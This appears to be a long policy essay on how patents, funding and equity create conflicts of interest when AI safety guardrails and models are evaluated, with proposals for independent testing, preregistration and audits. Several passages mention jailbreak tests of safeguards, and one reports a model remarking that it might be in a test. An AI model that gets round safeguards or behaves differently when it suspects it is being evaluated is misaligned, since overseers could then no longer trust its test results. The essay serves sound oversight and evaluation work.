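The DSIT licence could shrink a patent stake considerably. It is irrevocable and worldwide, and allows the government to authorise others to use the funded work, even in products for sale. The purpose must be "supporting other projects", but the agreement does not define how far that extends. If the government gave many developers permission to use a patented guardrail, few would have reason to pay for a licence. The government does not have to do this, so the size of the owner's remaining stake is uncertain. The licence does not cover patents that the recipient owned before the grant, so a researcher who arrives with a patent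 on the method keeps the whole stake.

ARIA's terms, by contrast, give more safety researchers something to gain from a good result. Recipients should try to commercialise results that have commercial potential, and they should normally tell ARIA 30 days before publishing so that it can discuss filing a patent first. If they plan to abandon a patent, they must give ARIA the chance to fund it or ask to take it over, which makes it harder to give the patent up. These terms make sense for an agency that wants research to become British products.

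The limit on what universities can take from start-ups has a similar effect. A university that licenses an ARIA-funded invention to a start-up can hold at most 10% of the company before outside investment, or charge a capped royalty instead. This reduces the university's conflict but leaves more for the founders, who may include the inventor. Suppose a good test result adds $10 million to the value of a start-up that has no other investors. If the university holds 10%, the founders gain $9 million, compared with $6 million if it held 40%. *Marine cloud brightening in a complex world*, a later ARIA contract for research in another field, still includes a schedule of royalty percentages.

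Private funders may set different terms. DSIT warns that researchers funded by its Alignment Project partners may have to sign other agreements. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the most important private funder. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, credits it with 30% to 40% of all tracked money for AI safety. That figure is rough, since the article describes the same $336 million once as the organisation's AI safety funding and once as its giving to all causes. But if the share is close to right, a patent clause in Coefficient Giving's grants could affect more safety researchers than either British contract.

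A grant contract can also solve the main legal problem with pledges. Pfizer and BioNTech lost their contract argument partly because they had given Moderna nothing for its promise. A funder pays the researcher's institution, so it can demand an irrevocable free licence in return and sue if the institution breaks the agreement. For patents on safety methods, this is probably the most practical way to shrink the stake, because the institution agrees before anyone knows what the patent is worth.

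### FrontierMath

Funding terms can create a conflict and prevent researchers from disclosing it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI released in November 2024, but the first version of Epoch's paper did not mention the company. Epoch added an acknowledgement on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark for its o3 model. The funding became widely known only in January 2025, after a user of the forum LessWrong complained that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it.

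Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, replied on the forum that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funding or OpenAI's access to the data until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI could see much of the benchmark but had agreed verbally not to train on it, and that Epoch was withholding some problems as a check. Epoch later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems.

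OpenAI had paid for the test, owned most of it and announced its own result on it while many readers knew nothing about the arrangement. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems or that its score was wrong. The same could happen if a patent owner paid a university to test the owner's guardrail. Researchers can refuse to keep the funder's name secret and can put any limits on the funder's access in writing before they sign.

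### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Large AI companies pay many employees partly in equity, including people who judge whether a new model is safe to release. If one of these evaluators holds $2 million in shares and a delayed release would lower the company's value by 5%, recommending the delay would cost that person $100,000. Some people in AI safety have proposed paying evaluators entirely in cash, which would keep their recommendations from directly affecting their wealth.

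The most common objection to replacing equity with cash is the cost. By one 2024 estimate, mid-level engineers and researchers at the largest AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for 1,000 employees would cost nearly $600 million a year. But only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks, and for 50 people the cost would be about $28 million. A large company could raise that by selling some of the shares it would otherwise have given them.

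Deciding who counts as an evaluator is hard. Engineers build the tests, managers interpret them and executives make the decision, so a rule that covers only one small team could leave most of the conflict in place. Employees might also refuse to join that team if they had to give up shares in a fast-growing company. Supporters of such a rule answer that companies should define who is responsible for these decisions anyway.

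Shares can also encourage caution, because a disaster could make them worthless. This effect is weaker for employees who expect to sell soon, and it does little to discourage risks that fall mainly on outsiders. The case for paying cash instead of shares seems strong for the few people whose judgement can stop a release, provided they also give up the shares they already hold. They could still face pressure from a manager who dislikes bad news.

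A company can pay employees a fixed bonus when it files a patent application for their invention, regardless of later test results. Paying them a share of the licensing income instead gives them a personal reason to want good results.

### Do patents pay for safety work?

The main argument against shrinking patent stakes is that these stakes may fund safety research nobody would otherwise do. A guardrail can take years to develop, and competitors can copy it quickly once it is public. A small company that cannot charge them for using it may never recover its costs. Without patents, the company might also keep the method secret, which would make the guardrail harder for outsiders to examine.

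Grants are an unreliable substitute for patent income. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that revenue at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, although it could keep working by drawing on its savings. It also reports that Coefficient Giving declined a $1 million request from Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation, and that large AI companies then released features similar to Coordinal's tools. A patent might have let Coordinal charge those companies, but only if its claims covered their features, and suing a large company could easily have cost more than the grant.

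The largest developers do not seem to need this incentive. PatentVest, a patent analysis firm, concluded in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic patent their products but not the underlying science. Anthropic acquired nearly all of its patents from others, and the one family it filed itself covers an AI agent that operates a computer. Both companies still do a great deal of safety research, but they can fund it from investment and sales, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what a start-up or university needs.

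Typical royalties might not pay for much research either. In the university example, expected royalties after a good result total $72,000 for the researcher and the university combined, while the average Alignment Project grant in the first round was £450,000. Patents could fund a large programme if a regulator made the method compulsory, but developers would then have to pay to comply with a safety rule. If the method stayed optional, some developers would avoid the fee by using a worse guardrail.

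A patent that earns enough to fund years of research also gives its inventor a strong reason to want the method to test well. It is reasonable to accept that conflict for a method that would not otherwise exist, as long as the inventor does not control the test. When public money has already paid for a method, the case for a patent as an incentive is much weaker, and funders could reasonably require a free licence.

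## Dividing the work so that the inventor does not decide the result

An inventor who keeps a patent stake can contribute to a study without controlling its result. The team can give the steps that determine the result to people who gain nothing from a good score, and leave the inventor the steps that need inside knowledge.

### Who should do each step

For a test of a patented guardrail, the work could be divided like this:

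| Step | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the method | Inventor | Nobody else knows the settings and intended use as well |
| Choosing comparisons | Someone without a stake, after hearing the inventor's suggestions | An inventor may pick a weak rival or leave a strong one untuned |
| Writing held-out tests | Someone without a stake | The choice of attacks can decide the result |
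| Fixing the pass mark | People who would rely on the guardrail | They bear the cost if it fails |
| Running the test | Someone without a stake, using settings the inventor has approved | An inventor could rerun a disappointing test without reporting it |
| Scoring the answers | People who do not know which system produced each answer | Many answers are borderline |
| Analysing the scores | Someone without a stake, following a written plan | Excluding a few cases can turn a failure into a pass |
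| Deciding to publish | The whole team, before the study starts | Afterwards, the patent owner would have a reason to hold back a bad result |

Inventors should be free to suggest harder attacks for the held-out test, but not to remove any or see the ones that other people write.

The handover to the tester needs the most care, because an outsider may set up the guardrail wrongly. To prevent this, the inventor can try the guardrail on practice prompts, choose the settings and confirm in writing that it works as intended. The tester then freezes that version and opens the held-out prompts. If someone later finds a setup error, the team can report the scores from both before and after the repair.

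An inventor's instructions can also bias a comparison. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) had an AI agent make the same sixty changes to two versions of a web application, one of which used OfficeFloor, a software framework that Sagenschneider created. The study measured how much different prompts changed the way the agent organised the code, and they changed it very little in the OfficeFloor version. But the agent's guide for OfficeFloor was longer and more prescriptive, and included instructions to split the work into small functions. Sagenschneider thought this guide was necessary because AI models have been trained on little OfficeFloor code, but accepts that it may explain part of the result. A tester without a stake in OfficeFloor could have run the study both with and without the guide.

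If a small team cannot hand over every step, it should start by having outsiders write the held-out tests. A badly chosen test is hard to fix after the study, but outsiders can redo the scoring and analysis if the team releases the raw answers. Two laboratories could write tests for each other at little cost, though each would then have a reason to be lenient.

### Fixing the plan before the results

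Giving a step to someone else works better if that person also commits to a plan. Registration means depositing a dated copy of the plan in a public registry before the study begins. A protocol lock, in which the team stops changing the plan on a set date and may give a copy to a witness, is weaker because readers have to take the team's word or the witness's. Teams that need to keep their test prompts secret during the study can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the prompts, and release the prompts afterward.

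The plan for a guardrail test should specify the version being tested, the threat, the competing guardrails and the time allowed for tuning each guardrail. It should also set the number of prompts, the pass mark, the acceptable rate of false alarms and the rule for excluding a prompt. In the earlier example, a researcher raised a guardrail's score from 85% to 90.4% by rereading only the attacks that got through. A rule to reread either all 200 prompts or none would have prevented that.

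A threshold fixed in advance can also stop a team from reinterpreting a failure. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) tested software from their own organisation. One test checked whether a score could separate claims that the evidence contradicted from claims it did not address. They measured this by AUC, the chance that the score ranks a random pair of examples in the right order. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They had registered a minimum of 0.65, and the result was 0.008.

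Ozturk and Aydiner reported the result as a failure. The score was almost perfectly backwards, so reversing it would have given an AUC of 0.992. A developer with no registered minimum might have done that and announced a near-perfect detector. The reversed score might be useful, but only a new test on fresh data could show that.

An inventor who has already run the guardrail on the test prompts can register a pass mark knowing that the guardrail will meet it, and the registration won't show that earlier run. This is another reason for somebody else to hold the prompts. Registering the hypothesis but not the analysis also lets an inventor choose the analysis after seeing the results. Sagenschneider froze the sixty changes and their hidden tests two days before the first run, but defined the study's main statistics after the runs, and says so. The paper also reports results that favour the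 rival framework, which was $0.15 cheaper and 48 seconds faster per change.

Blinded scoring hides which system produced each answer from the people or models grading it. Removing the systems' names may not be enough, because a grader will soon recognise a guardrail that always refuses in the same words. The tester should therefore replace every refusal with a standard phrase.

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Dense BYOK*, compared their own company's AI research assistant with two competitors on twenty tasks. They fixed the scoring rules in advance and used an AI judge, but the judge could work out from the files which product had made them. The rules also gave credit for recording the software used in each analysis. All twenty sets of files from the company's product included such a record, and none from Claude Science, a competitor, did. According to Anthropic's documentation,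 the Claude Science application keeps a record internally, but the team did not check it. Fixing the rules early stops people from adjusting them to the results, but it does not make them neutral if an interested party wrote them. Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and call for independent replication.

The last commitment is to publish whatever the study finds. Some journals review a study's plan and accept the paper before the results exist. Without such a journal, the patent owner can sign a contract that lets the independent testers publish on their own. The contract can allow a short, fixed delay for a patent filing. It can also let the team withhold working attack prompts that would help criminals, as long as the team still publishes the success rates.

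### The Judge Agent study

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) shows how much these safeguards can achieve and where they can fall short. It evaluates a system in which a language model writes simulations of physical processes. A component called the Judge checks the mathematics before the code runs and the answer afterwards. The Judge is not an AI safety method. Yang is the paper's only author and the sole founder of the company developing the system, and calls this a significant conflict of interest.

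Twelve scientists from 12 institutions each submitted six problems they had already solved with other tools. A coordinator with no tie to the company collected all 72 before the system attempted any. Yang finalised the protocol, including the definition of a correct answer, on 15 December 2025 and shared it with the coordinator. The first task ran on 8 January 2026. The scientists compared the system's answers with their own. The system succeeded on 64 of the 72 tasks (89%) with the Judge and on 38 (53%) without it.

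Under this arrangement, Yang did not choose the problems or have the only say on whether an answer was right. Those are two of the most important decisions, so the result is much stronger evidence than one from a founder's own test set would have been.

The timing is harder to verify because Yang submitted the protocol to a public registry only after the study. The coordinator could confirm that the protocol did not change before then, but the paper does not name the coordinator.

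That gap affects the headline figure. The 64 successes include six answers that the system's own quality check flagged as suspect, and only 58 (80.6%) were full successes. Yang reports resolving five of the six flags after consultation and treats the sixth as a false alarm, so counting them may be reasonable. But readers cannot see whether the locked protocol said to count them. A supplementary table makes it possible to compare the two ways of counting:

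| Definition of success | With the Judge | Without the Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, including flagged answers | 64 of 72 (89%) | 38 of 72 (53%) | 36 points |
| Correct and passed the quality check | 58 of 72 (81%) | 28 of 72 (39%) | 42 points |

The stricter definition lowers the success rate but makes the Judge look more useful. Yang also counted three badly posed problems as unsuccessful, although the Judge was right to reject them. These choices did not all favour the product, but a public protocol would have shown which ones Yang made in advance.

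In the replication, three outside researchers reran only the 12 development problems, which Yang had used to design the Judge's checks, and all 12 succeeded. Yang accepts that success on these problems is expected. The reruns are good evidence that the software works on other people's computers, but not that it solves new problems. Rerunning even a random dozen of the 72 outside tasks would have been more informative. Yang says those tasks are publicly archived, so other researchers can still rerun them.

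Yang's other main figure depends more on the company's own tests. Yang reports that the Judge cut undetected errors from 42% to 1.5% across 134 cases, 62 of which were either development problems or difficult inputs that Yang had devised. The 1.5% represents two errors that the Judge missed, but the supplement's list of difficult inputs shows three, which would make it 2.2%. The main text and the supplement also name different language models as the system's default. An independent analyst would probably have caught these discrepancies.

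Yang's competing-interests statement declares a financial stake in the technology but does not mention a patent. A patent may still exist, and the code's MIT licence does not settle the question because it does not mention patents. The conflict exists either way, because a good result helps the company.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Whoever sets the pass mark also has to decide how many trials the study needs. Suppose each attack has the same chance p of getting past a guardrail, and the attacks are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

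(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a guardrail stops all 300 attacks in a test, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no failures.

The bound holds only for attacks like those in the test. If all 300 were blunt requests for dangerous information, the result doesn't show how well the system resists requests disguised as fiction, and a determined attacker will look for whatever the testers left out. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty attacks, each reworded ten times, may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would support a bound of only about 10%.

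A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If the inventor then persuades the team to exclude that trial because the prompt was not dangerous, the bound falls back to 1%. Because one exclusion can improve the result this much, someone with no stake in the result should decide what to exclude.

The same calculation applies to some of Yang's results. For the 12 successes on development problems, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate, even ignoring that Yang had designed the checks around those problems. Three people repeating the same 12 problems does not produce 36 independent trials. In another experiment, the system's quality check flagged none of 200 medical scans. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.5% on how often the check raises an alarm, not on how often the system makes a mistake.

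### University management plans

Many universities already divide research in this way when a researcher has a financial conflict. The University of Kansas' *Inventor Conflict of Interest Policy, Management of* requires the university to recruit, as early as practicable, a lead investigator without a conflict if an investigator or the university has a financial stake in a technology. Inventors can continue to lead only if they show that finding a qualified replacement is impracticable and if the university approves a management plan.

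Safety researchers could easily overuse that exception, because the inventor of a new method nearly always knows the most about it. But other people may still be able to run the test, and software is easier to hand over than a surgical technique.

Kansas has further rules for inventors who are the only people qualified to do the research. They ordinarily may not sit on the board of the company commercialising the technology, though they can keep their shares. They may join its scientific advisory board but must take no part in decisions about their research. The university can also order audits by a disinterested party.

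The University of Utah's *Management* lists conditions that a committee can impose on any researcher with a conflict. The committee can bar the researcher from collecting or analysing data, require blinding, and have a colleague without a conflict approve the methods and results before the paper goes to a journal. It can also require researchers to recuse themselves from negotiating licences on the university's behalf. If the committee decides that no plan would work, the researcher must give up the financial interest or leave the study.

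Utah bars subordinates from reviewing the paper, but its data clauses require only a team member or third party without a conflict. Under that wording, the inventor's doctoral student could score the guardrail. The student has no stake in the patent but depends on someone who does. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Conflicts of interest in technology transfer* notes that subordinates may feel pressure to produce results that suit their supervisor, even if the supervisor tries not to exert any. The University of Louisville has a stricter rule for research on human subjects. Without a review board's approval, inventors may neither lead a study that uses their licensed technology nor supervise the person who leads it.

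Rules like Louisville's may not cover much AI safety research, because a test that runs stored prompts through a guardrail has no human subjects. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *FCOI Standard Management Plan Example* likewise requires an independent reviewer of the data analysis only for some studies of people. Other rules apply only once a company is involved. The University of Illinois' *Creating Conflict Management Plans*, for instance, requires a plan if a staff member's start-up licenses a university-owned invention that the staff member devised. A pending patent application with no licensee would not meet that condition. Research groups that these rules don't cover can adopt similar terms voluntarily, and a funder or journal could ask them to.

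### Protecting students

Students need separate protection because a supervisor with a patent stake may also control their degree and funding. Washington State University's medical college has a template for these cases, the *Conflict of Interest Student Management Plan Standard Operating Procedure*. It requires a graduate student whose thesis relates to the supervisor's company to form a thesis committee within a month of starting. The committee must meet at least three times a year, most of its faculty members must have no ties to the company, and a co-owner of the company cannot chair it. The supervisor can delay publication for a patent filing by no more than 60 days.

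Suppose a student finds that the supervisor's patented guardrail fails against disguised requests. The supervisor might sincerely believe the test was unfair and keep asking for more experiments. A committee with an independent majority can decide the work is finished, and the 60-day limit prevents a patent filing from being used as an excuse for indefinite delay.

At Kansas, inventors with a financial interest in a licensed technology may not decide the pay, promotion or tenure of people in their department who do research on it. They can still make recommendations if they disclose the conflict to whoever decides, so they keep some influence. Wisconsin requires researchers to disclose the conflict in writing to everyone they supervise and explain where to take concerns, but a student may be reluctant to complain about a supervisor. In complex cases, UNC-Chapel Hill appoints a committee that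 meets the research group, so trainees can raise concerns with independent people without filing a complaint.

### When a licensing office controls the code

Independent testers also need access to the system, and a patent can affect who gets it. *Neurons Are All You Need* (Alzagatiti, Glanzman and colleagues, 2026) describes NURESA, a way of copying what one AI model has learned into another without retraining the second. Two of the five authors are inventors on a patent application, and one of them co-owns it with the University of California. Anyone who wants the data or code must apply to UCLA's Technology Development Group, which handles the university's patents and licences. According to the paper, the group must "adjudicate access" because of the patent status.

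The NURESA paper makes a privacy claim that outsiders have good reason to test, although NURESA is not mainly a safety method. The team attacked the copied material to see whether it revealed which examples were in the training data. For the larger of two language models, the attack achieved an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing, compared with 0.87 for an attack on the full model. For the smaller model, the figures were 0.58 and 0.81. The team tried only one attack of this kind and one that tried to reconstruct training data, and it acknowledges that these do not rule out leaks. Outsiders could test stronger attacks much more easily if they had the code.

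The performance claims would also benefit from an outside analyst. On a mathematics test, the model that received the copied material scored 88% as high as the fully trained one, but the paper's figures imply that it would have scored about 59% as high without it. The transfer therefore produced roughly 70% of the improvement that full training did, which is still substantial but less impressive than 88%.

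UCLA's licensing office also has a conflict of interest, because the university could lose licence income if an outsider broke the privacy protection. Nothing indicates that the office has refused anyone, and the authors promise to release the full details when a journal publishes the paper. Publishing code after filing generally does not endanger a patent on what the application already describes, so a pending application alone is a weak reason to keep the code from testers. The university may still have good reasons for caution, such as an improvement it has not yet tried to patent.

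Universities could give this decision to an office that does not negotiate licences, publish the criteria, and set a deadline for replying. Testers could agree to use the code only for evaluation, and the university could agree to let them publish without its approval.

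## External tests and audits

Even when colleagues without a stake do the scoring and analysis, the inventor's employer or university usually still runs the study. In an external audit, a separate organisation chooses the tests, runs them and reports the results, while the inventor only explains the method. This is a stronger check than a replication that the authors arrange themselves. But auditors also have clients and funders, and some hold their own patents.

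### What makes an auditor independent

An outside group that audits a university's patented guardrail should have no stake in the guardrail or in a competing one, since a competitor would gain if it failed. The group also should not have helped design the guardrail, because an auditor who recommended the alarm threshold, for example, would be checking their own advice.

The university can pay for the audit, as companies pay the accountants who examine their books, if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Even with a fixed fee, the auditor may still hope for more work. Suppose the auditor hopes for five further contracts worth $400,000 each, and a harsh report would cut the chance of winning each one from 90% to 60%. The harsh report would cost the auditor $600,000 in expected revenue. The inventor in the earlier university example stood to gain only $20,000 from a good result, so a badly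 chosen auditor could have a larger stake than the inventor.

The auditor also needs enough access to measure the guardrail's effect separately from the rest of the product. If a chatbot's underlying model refuses 80% of attacks by itself, and the guardrail stops half of the rest, the product stops 90%. An auditor who can only send prompts to the finished product sees the 90% and may credit the guardrail with it. If the auditor can also test a version with the guardrail switched off, they can work out that the guardrail stops half of the attacks the model doesn't refuse.

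The auditor must be free to publish an unfavorable result. The patent owner can reasonably check a draft for confidential details, or ask for time to repair a weakness before attackers read about it. But if the owner can block the report, readers will mostly see favorable audits.

### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act sets conditions for notified bodies, the organisations that governments authorise to certify some high-risk AI systems. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also deals with outside assessors, is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the Act. ISO/IEC 42006, also from 2025, is an international standard for firms that certify how companies manage AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of management systems in every field. In the United States, the main laws are California's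 SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover large developers.

| Text | Rules on outside assessors | Patents and other intellectual property |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 31 and 78 | Notified bodies must be independent of the provider, its competitors and other operators with an economic interest in the system. They may not help design or market high-risk systems, or do consultancy that compromises their judgement | No rule on the assessor's patents. Assessors must protect the provider's intellectual property and trade secrets |
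| EU code of practice | Independent external evaluators must test models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions | No rule on the evaluator's patents. Evaluators must agree to protect confidential business information |
| ISO/IEC 42006, with 17021-1 | Certifiers must control threats to their impartiality and may not offer consultancy on management systems | The general standard lists ownership and finances as possible threats, but not patents |
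| California SB 53 | Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks | Developers may redact trade secrets |
| New York RAISE Act | Broadly similar to California's | Developers may redact trade secrets |

The intellectual property provisions in these texts mostly protect the developer's secrets from the assessor. Article 31 comes closest to covering an assessor's patent. A notified body that owned a patent on the guardrail, or on a rival one, would struggle to show that it was independent of the provider and its competitors. The article does not separately ban fees that depend on the result, but such fees would be hard to reconcile with its general duty of impartiality. Few safety methods will ever reach a notified body, however, because the Act lets the providers of many high-risk systems assess their own systems.

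The code of practice is more relevant to the guardrails and monitors around large language models. It requires evaluators to have expertise and good information security. A developer can go without evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. The code also requires "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice, so two developers could both comply even if one shared far more than the other.

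Anthropic reports that it holds an ISO certificate for its AI management system. The certificate is evidence that a certifier examined the company's procedures, but not that any particular guardrail stops a given share of attacks.

California and New York do not require developers to hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer hire at least one to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports, and presents this as going further than both states' laws. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for federal legislation, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Such a law would create a large market for evaluators and would need its own rule on their patents, because the existing texts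 do not include one.

International commitments are weaker. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which six countries and ten companies signed in November, promises outside testing only "where appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large developers' industry body, uses the same words in a report on third-party assessments. This wording lets developers decide when their own work needs checking, though it may be sensible because not every small update needs an audit. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call is too weak. A patent owner who declined to have a guardrail audited would probably not be violating the Call.

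### How evaluators work in practice

Five organisations illustrate the choices for external tests and audits. METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. Apollo Research tests models for deception and describes its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). FAR.AI, a research non-profit that also does paid consulting, publishes its terms in *We are committed to transparency*. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models and explains this work in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. AVERI promotes audits and auditing standards. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

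| Evaluator | Payment | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations and a small contract with the European AI Office; free use of models, but no money from AI companies | Whatever each developer agrees to share | Free to publish what rests on public information; a developer may have the right to block the rest |
| Apollo Research | Usually market-rate fees from the organisations it evaluates, never dependent on the result | Depends on the developer | Removes sensitive information; shares each project as widely as its risks allow |
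| FAR.AI | Mostly grants and donations; at most 10% of revenue from for-profit AI developers | Public models, and unreleased ones under contract | Keeps the right to publish insights that are not confidential |
| AI Security Institute | Public money | Voluntary agreements with developers | Has reported results without naming the models |
| AVERI | No cash from frontier developers, but accepts free use of their models | Argues for deep access to non-public information | Publishes proposals for how others should audit |

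METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, and gave this as an example of its conflicting incentives. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It still accepts free access to models, which was Barnes's other example. AVERI makes the same distinction between money and free access, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Free access is still worth money, and the company providing it can withdraw it.

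Apollo holds that evaluators should earn a fair price for their work, as in other industries. Its policy is to refuse fees that depend on an evaluation's outcome, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. This avoids the most obvious problems, but Apollo still has a reason to want repeat business. FAR.AI limits that incentive by capping its income from commercial AI developers at a tenth of its revenue.

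The AI Security Institute doesn't depend on fees, but if it tested a guardrail that its own Alignment Project had funded, it would have some reason to hope the guardrail worked. The natural solution is to have another body test it.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, so that no company pays its own assessor directly. A fund would work just as well for patented guardrails, with owners paying a standard fee and the fund choosing the auditor. It would need managers whom the owners could not appoint or dismiss, because otherwise the owners as a group could still favour lenient auditors.

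### Access and the right to publish

A June report by METR (2026) on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol is unusually open about the limits of an outside evaluation. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a risk questionnaire. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report. METR understood that the teams were checking only for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

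This does not make METR's findings unreliable, and publishing the terms lets readers judge for themselves. But if a developer blocks some reports, the published ones can be completely honest and still give too favourable a picture, as can happen when benchmark results go unpublished.

Evaluators sometimes publish unwelcome findings. In May METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not adequately support it. It criticised the staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right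 to leave some of its evidence out of the public report. An auditor of a patented monitor should also assess what the owner leaves out, because an owner can mislead readers by withholding results as easily as by misreporting them.

Developers can also punish an evaluator without breaking any agreement, by not inviting it back. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes this point about METR, which is independent of company money but has no right to see unreleased models. The EU's AI Act partly remedies this by letting the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and require the developer to give access.

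Some evaluators want a permanent presence inside the companies. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose earlier in development, and called for embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. That month Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). An embedded evaluator could see how many versions of a guardrail its inventors tried before publishing the best one, which no outside test can reveal. But someone who works beside the inventors for a year may come to share their hopes for the method. Accounting firms address a similar problem by rotating lead audit partners, and AI evaluators could do the same.

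FAR.AI's policy is a good model for publication. It will withhold a finding to prevent harm, for example until a developer has fixed a weakness, but not to protect a company from competition. It also refuses any agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on public models. In July 2026 it tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. Two withstood the attacks, and each of the other two failed at a cost of less than $300. Readers can learn a great deal from such a result without seeing the attacks. Guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, as summarised by the AI Security Institute, similarly recommends that evaluators be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details.

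### Auditors with patents or products of their own

An auditor may own a patent on the test instead of on the method being tested. For example, a firm that patents a tool for generating difficult guardrail test cases earns more if regulators require it, so the firm gains from reporting that the tool finds faults other tests miss. The patent can also hinder replication, because another evaluator might need a licence from the firm whose audit it wants to check. The firm could prevent this by promising a free licence to anyone who wants to repeat the audit.

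An auditor that sells fixes has a reason to find faults. HiddenLayer, the security company that has applied to patent a guardrail, could probably test other companies' guardrails expertly, but customers who lost confidence in those products might buy HiddenLayer's instead. A critical report from such an auditor can still be accurate. It needs the same disclosure as an inventor's favourable report, though any bias is likely to be against the product being tested.

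Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It has investors and a separate team that builds products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents. The company bought intellectual property from its former non-profit at a price based on an outside firm's valuation, which protected the charity from selling too cheaply. The announcement does not mention patents. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders.

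A finding that AI agents often deceive people could increase demand for the monitors that Apollo Research sells. Nothing indicates that this incentive has influenced its evaluations. In October, Apollo reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less than earlier models, a result unlikely to help it sell monitors. It added that the model also remarked more often that it might be in a test, which made the improvement less certain. The caveat is reasonable, but a biased evaluator might have included it too, which shows why a conflict of interest is so hard to judge from outside.

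Apollo's published policy excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under review. As worded, the rule does not cover an interest in a competing product, although Apollo describes it as only part of an internal policy. Accounting has a stricter rule. After the collapse of Enron, which had also paid its auditor large consulting fees, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. An equivalent rule for AI would stop an evaluator from selling a monitor to a developer whose monitors it audits. Such a ban would be disruptive while so few organisations can do the work, but excluding the evaluator from that one audit would be much less so.

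Patents can also arise from the audit itself. FAR.AI may assign the intellectual property from contract work to the client, so it has no patent to protect when it tests the client's next model. But the client might then own a new way of testing guardrails and could refuse to license it to other evaluators. A better contract would give the client the rights to any repair and leave the test free for anyone to use. If an evaluator's employee helped invent the repair, that employee's name would belong on the patent, and someone else should do the next audit.

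No common standard settles these questions yet. MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*, a description of research projects for trainees, lists standards for conflicts of interest among the topics still to be worked on. Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing*, a summary of a paper led by Brundage (2026), describes a proposal for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that inspects accounting firms. Such a body could keep a register of evaluators' patents and products so that each client would not have to search for them.

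### When a patent can block a test

Testing a patented invention is a way of using it, so the owner may be able to forbid the test. This seldom matters when the owner has invited the auditor, because the invitation normally includes permission. It also matters little when someone sends prompts to a public chatbot, since the company's own computers carry out the patented steps. The problem arises when an auditor builds a copy of the method, perhaps because the owner refused access or the product lacks settings the auditor wants to try. An outsider who rebuilt NURESA from the published paper could face this problem if the patent were granted.

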